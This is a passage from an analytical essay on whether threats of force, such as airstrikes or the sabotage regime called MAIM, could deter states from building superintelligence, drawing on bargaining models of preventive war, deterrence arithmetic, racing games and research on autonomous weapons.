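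Bombing also leaves much of the knowledge intact. After the strike on Sharif, Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, wrote, "Knowledge is rooted in our being." That is partly bravado, since killing scientists and destroying data do slow research. But Iraq's engineers switched to a different method after Osirak, and AI researchers could respond to a strike by working on better algorithms with smaller, hidden clusters. The strike would then have turned a project that enforcers could watch from space into one they could not find. The delay might still be worthwhile if states used it to agree on inspections everywhere. Inspectors could learn more than bombers about a ban's declared sites, and the Iranian case suggests that an enforcer may not be able to use both bombing and inspections.

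The record of attacks on nuclear programs offers much less support for bombing a drone factory, because a nearby workshop can make the same drones. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Russia's large drone factory at Yelabuga since April 2024, but Russia expanded the factory and went on to launch far more drones than before.

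## Whether the threat of force would prevent wars or start them

The record of past attacks leaves out weapons programs that governments never began because they feared an attack. A threat that works does little harm, because nobody has to carry it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a halt to dangerous AI could last without such a threat: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Critics reply that such threats could start a war between great powers. Who is right depends mostly on how likely a strike seems to the government building the system, and on how much power the finished system would give that government.

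### How likely a strike has to be

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a forbidden AI system. Compared with its present position, it gains 0.4 if it succeeds and loses 0.5 if another state strikes the project. If *s* is the chance of a strike, the project's expected value is 0.4 × (1 − *s*) − 0.5 × *s*, or 0.4 − 0.9*s*. This is negative, and the threat deters the government, only if it thinks a strike is more than about 44 percent likely.

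A strike happens only if the enforcer finds the project and then carries out the attack. If the enforcer carries out its threats half the time, it must detect more than about 89 percent of projects.

| How often enforcers carry out the threat | Share of projects they must detect |
|---|---|
| Always | 44% |
| 80% of the time | 56% |
| 50% of the time | 89% |
| 45% of the time | 99% |
| 40% of the time | Impossible |

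Better satellites therefore can't make up for an enforcer that usually backs down.

These payoffs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If success would bring 0.9 instead of 0.4, a strike has to be more than 64 percent likely to deter the builder. If success still brings 0.4 but a strike would leave the builder only 0.1 worse off, for example because hackers spoil a training run that the owner can restart, it has to be more than 80 percent likely. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals sabotage any bid for dominance through AI, because most of the sabotage is meant to be mild.

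A government that expects a rival to build the system first might value holding back at −0.3 rather than zero, and it would then be deterred only if the chance of a strike were above 78 percent. Mistaken strikes also weaken deterrence. If a government that obeys the ban still faces a 10 percent chance of being bombed by mistake, the chance of a strike on violators has to be above 50 percent to deter it. So a threat works best when the builder can see that its rivals have stopped too, and that stopping will keep it safe.

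All these chances are the builder's own estimates, which supports Yudkowsky's argument for announcing the threat. But announcing it may not be enough. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes how Russia refused Japan's repeated offers of a compromise over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, largely because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and a plan for exploiting them. Japan could not prove this without revealing the plan and making it less likely to work, and the two countries went to war in 1904.

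A state that could cripple a rival's data center by hacking would be in Japan's position. If it demonstrated the attack, the rival would fix the flaw, but if it kept the method secret, the rival might not believe the threat. A threat to use missiles is more convincing because everyone already knows what missiles do.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A state may also want to attack when nobody has broken a rule. Fearon reasons that because war is wasteful, both sides should prefer to agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have settled. One reason they sometimes fail is that a state whose power is growing cannot guarantee that it won't demand more once it is stronger.

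In a simple example, two states divide something worth 1 today and another 1 tomorrow, and whoever wins a war today takes both. The stronger state would win with probability 0.7 now, but with probability 0.3 once its rival has a new weapon. Fighting a war, whenever it happens, subtracts 0.1 from the stronger state's total.

War today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the stronger state. If it keeps the peace, the rival can give it at most the whole 1 today. Tomorrow the rival will offer it no more than 0.2, because a war then would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it. Peace is worth at most 1.2 in total, so the stronger state fights.

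The rival would promise a better share to prevent this. If it could guarantee 0.4 tomorrow, peace could be worth 1.4 and there would be no war. But both states know that tomorrow the rival will have the weapon and no reason to keep its promise. Neither state is mistaken about the odds, and neither has to be aggressive by nature. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the bad bargain it will get in peacetime once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He thinks this explains the 1991 war over Kuwait, since Iraq was not going to invade the United States but might have gained much more leverage over the oil supply.

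A trusted halt removes the motive for war. If the rival gives up the weapon and the odds stay at 0.7, the two states can split the stake 0.7 to 0.3 on both days. The stronger state gets 1.4, more than the 1.3 it would get from war. The rival gets 0.6, the same as it would get from war before subtracting its own costs. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength this way, because it avoids being attacked. European powers sometimes did something similar when they let their neighbours take compensating territory.

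This depends on the stronger state trusting its rival. If the rival is secretly finishing the weapon, the stronger state will get 0.2 tomorrow instead of 0.7. Once the stronger state puts the chance of cheating above 20 percent, it prefers war even to this fair split. The rival could offset more suspicion by conceding more today, but accepting inspections would require it to give up less. This is the best argument for the inspection clauses in the draft superintelligence agreement, and it holds even for a government that cares only about power and doesn't believe superintelligence would kill anyone.

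In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. States fight when the shift in power between one bargain and the next is larger than what they would save by keeping the peace. In his model, war permanently destroys part of whatever the states are dividing. If it destroys a tenth, and the states care about the distant future, a sudden shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to start a war. If the shift is smaller, the growing state can concede enough to keep its rival from attacking.

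History fits this argument only roughly. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

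A large shift in power creates a motive to attack, but governments often don't act on it. The clearest example is the United States, which had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, knew that this would not last, and did not attack the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes in those years, though he mainly wanted to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. The American government had few bombs and a public that was tired of war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

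Superintelligence might shift the balance of power more than the atomic bomb did. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, gives a chance above 50 percent that a country that developed it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Countries normally punish a state that breaks its treaties by cutting trade or military ties. They could not do this to such a powerful state, so they would have little reason to trust promises it made beforehand.

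The post suggests two remedies. Better lie detection might show whether leaders mean to keep their treaties, and developers might train a superintelligence to refuse to help its own government disempower other countries. Both require a great deal of trust in technology that the other side controls. Leaders who sincerely intend to share power may also change their minds or lose office. A halt requires less trust, since inspectors only need to check what a country is building now.

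The post also warns that transparency could make war more likely, because a country that learned how far ahead its rival was might become more willing to attack. In the two-day example, this would happen if inspectors discovered the weapon shortly before it was ready. This is a reason to start inspections early, while there is still time to bargain.

### Objections to MAIM and to airstrikes

#### An unclear line

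In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, which MAIM lacks because an AI project becomes a bid for dominance gradually, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), MAIM assumes that there is some level of progress that outsiders can both see and stop in time to prevent superintelligence. Yudkowsky's proposal shares this assumption.

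Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make their escalating responses public, from espionage up to missiles, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. AI programs might conduct the inspections and report only whether a site was complying, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

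This only partly answers the objection, because a builder can learn from a public ladder what its rivals might do, but not which training run would provoke them. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise this gap, since they list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no fixed technical solution. Yudkowsky's cap on computing power is a much clearer threshold, although it would have to change as algorithms improved.

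#### Hidden and hardened sites

A government that expects an attack can put its data centre under a mountain. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Rivals could also recruit insiders, sabotage the site during construction or, as a last resort, threaten something else the builder values. Hendrycks and colleagues also want a formal understanding against such fortifications, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

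The points about cost and delay are good. The last resort is much more dangerous, because it threatens something other than the AI project, and sabotage is supposed to be safer than war because it is limited to that project.

A hidden project also does not always need a huge building. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that deterrence can slow AI progress but probably not stop it for good, because algorithms and chips keep improving. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, saying that the standoff should not last for decades and that states should use it to set up verification.

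#### Attacks on nuclear powers

A nuclear power has strong reasons to defy an ultimatum. It may think the enforcer is bluffing, or fear that giving in once will lead to more demands. The enforcer must then either back down, which teaches other countries to ignore its next threat, or bomb a country that can destroy its cities.

Yudkowsky accepts some risk of nuclear war because he thinks the alternative is worse, and he hopes that a plain warning would prevent a miscalculation. Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks "likely unnecessary". They want states to develop more ways to disrupt AI projects with cyberattacks, and to build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

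Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the milder methods will keep working. A state-backed project would be far better guarded than today's companies, and might have large numbers of AIs looking for flaws in its software. They note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. If sabotage stopped working, a government would have only missiles left, and might fire on a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

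Remote sites would reduce deaths, but they might make leaders more willing to attack. That willingness helps deterrence as long as everyone understands the rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about the person who doesn't get the word, a phrase from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. After an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on the most dangerous day of the crisis, President Kennedy remarked that there was always somebody who didn't get the word.

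#### Pretexts

A government that wants a war for other reasons could claim to be preventing superintelligence. To guard against this, Article XII would forbid attackers to pursue wider aims and require them to publish their conditions for stopping. Yudkowsky asked governments not to frame anything as a conflict between national interests. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would confine any fighting to the AI projects.

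Inspections are the most useful of these, because they produce evidence that other countries can examine before an attack. The rest depends on the attacker's good faith, and American aims in the 2026 war with Iran went well beyond Iran's nuclear program.

#### Enforcement only against the weak

The remaining objection is that enforcers would bomb a poor country that built a computing cluster to look for new medicines but leave the superpowers alone. As written, Yudkowsky's rule avoids this because it exempts no country.

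Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence among the great powers, but would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI models from terrorists and small "pariah states", which they consider less predictable. Restricting access is better than bombing them, though the countries that could not buy chips would probably still call it unfair.

Selective enforcement would be unfair, and the deterrence arithmetic suggests it would also fail to stop the states that matter most. If enforcers would strike 80 percent of forbidden projects in weak states and 10 percent of those in nuclear states, then with the payoffs above, the weak states would stop and the nuclear states would continue. The nuclear states include the United States and China, the countries closest to superintelligence.

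MAIM at least threatens the countries that are ahead. But it deters them only if they believe the threat, which means believing that their rivals take superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it.

### The danger of racing

States that don't threaten each other's projects may race instead, so a threat of force shouldn't be compared only with peace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could also lead to nuclear war. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.

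Military AI could lead to war in several ways. A country about to lose an AI arms race has a motive for preventive war, as in Fearon's argument. Nuclear states would be under pressure to fire early if AI helped an enemy locate their missiles and submarines, or if they merely feared that it could. Fast autonomous weapons might attack the headquarters that control nuclear forces. Officers who rely on AI advice would have less time to notice an error or use a hotline. A race increases these risks by leaving less time for negotiation and making each side more suspicious.

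They present the choice as a game between two countries. The table shows the payoff to one of them, first as supporters of racing see it and then after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This country races | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |

In the original version of the game, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The revised version lowers the payoff when both sides race, to account for the risk of catastrophe. It also lowers the payoff from racing alone, because rivals could steal the model or attack the project, so a lead may not bring world domination.

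Even after the corrections, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so the table alone doesn't show that a country should hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which holds back makes a race less likely. They also leave open whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, partly because extinction could be much worse than domination by another country. A reliable penalty for racing would change the ranking if it made racing against a rival that races worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

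Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence and racing both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and that they cannot tell which raises it more. This weakens the objection that MAIM could lead to nuclear war, since an unrestrained race could too. The conclusion offers little support for MAIM, though, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer a verified agreement to either. An agreement would also slow the shift in power that makes preventive war tempting.

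### Whether military robots make leaders readier to fight

Autonomous weapons could also make war more likely by reducing the losses a government suffers when it fights. Gartzke makes the general argument in *Blood and Robots*. Theories of war assume that fighting brings losses, and the prospect of these losses restrains governments. Governments that can fight with little loss of human life are less restrained. He also expects their opponents to look for new ways to hurt them.

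In Powell's model, the less destructive a war would be, the smaller the sudden shift in the odds of winning that makes a state attack. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, the shift must be about 11 percentage points. If robots reduced the destruction to 2 percent, about 2 points would be enough. Shifts that small are common, for instance when a neighbour buys new aircraft. However, robots could reduce deaths among soldiers without protecting cities, so the total destruction might hardly fall.

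*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published by RAND in July 2026, examines the question in detail. It builds a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country, then considers how autonomous weapons would change their choices. It also tests whether robotic technology affects Russian public support for intervening in an imagined conflict.

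In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of the war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. RAND stresses that none of these effects is certain and that each would give America's competitors only a marginal incentive to use force. Moral arguments had the most influence on Russian support for the intervention, while robotic technology had no significant effect.

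The Russian result is mildly reassuring, but people in an authoritarian country may not say what they think about war, and their leaders don't need much public support to start one. The study also predates most of the fighting with autonomous drones in Ukraine. Its main result comes from a model, so it shows how robots could encourage war but doesn't measure how often they have.

RAND advises the United States to develop technology that improves its chance of winning and lowers the cost of mobilising, rather than technology that makes fighting cheaper. It reasons that a country able to arrive quickly and win is a more credible protector. This is sensible for deterring an invasion, but it is close to the opposite of a ban, and a rival could easily see the same robots as preparation for an attack.

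CLAWS (2026), an Indian military research institute, is more pessimistic. It uses a scenario exercise and two simple games to argue that autonomous weapons make escalation more likely, because they make armies more willing to take risks, make it harder for them to read each other's intentions, and leave less time for decisions. The exercise is fairly weak evidence because the researchers designed it themselves. But the point about time is plausible, since a machine can return fire before anyone knows whether the first shot was a mistake.

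### Many drones or one decisive project

The danger of autonomous weapons lies mainly in how armies use them once they have them. The weapons spread gradually, and both sides in Ukraine already have them. If a country's chance of winning a war rises by two or three percentage points a year as it adds autonomy to its drones, its neighbours have time to copy the drones, develop defences or negotiate a new bargain. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a change that slow gives no country a good reason for preventive war.

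The exception is a weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose two equal countries each had swarms that could destroy the other's aircraft on the ground. Each would win 56 percent of the wars it started and 44 percent of those its enemy started. In Powell's model, with the same cost of war, this 12-point gap is just enough to make every peaceful bargain unstable. Fearon doubts that leaders follow this logic fully, and points out that they did not even in July 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle. States could reduce the danger by limiting the number of swarms they keep near a border, since that number would be easier to check than the swarms' software.

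Threatening to bomb the factories would do little about either problem. A state gains little from making one more type of drone autonomous, so in principle a small risk of attack would deter it. If the state gains 0.05 when it isn't attacked and loses 0.5 when it is, a strike chance of just over 9 percent would be enough. But if enforcers detected a fifth of such projects and bombed a tenth of those they detected, the chance would be only 2 percent. They could raise it by bombing more often, but that would mean starting wars over software updates. Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend such strikes. They want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make their own drones.

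A single project that might give one state a decisive lead is different in almost every way. It could shift power suddenly and by far more than 11 points, so rivals would have a motive to attack before it was finished, whether or not anyone had signed a treaty or announced a threat. Success would also be valuable enough that a government might go ahead even if it expected to be attacked. If success was worth 0.9 and enforcers could detect 90 percent of such projects, they would have to carry out their threats more than 71 percent of the time to deter them, including against nuclear powers.

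A threat of force is most likely to prevent war if the countries making it also halt their own development. Inspectors would then give each country some reason to believe that its chances in a war would stay the same, and the threat would only have to deter the few governments still tempted to cheat. If the United States threatened to bomb Chinese data centers while continuing to build its own, China would gain nothing by stopping. It would expect to grow weaker relative to the United States every year, and it might decide to fight while it still had a chance of winning.
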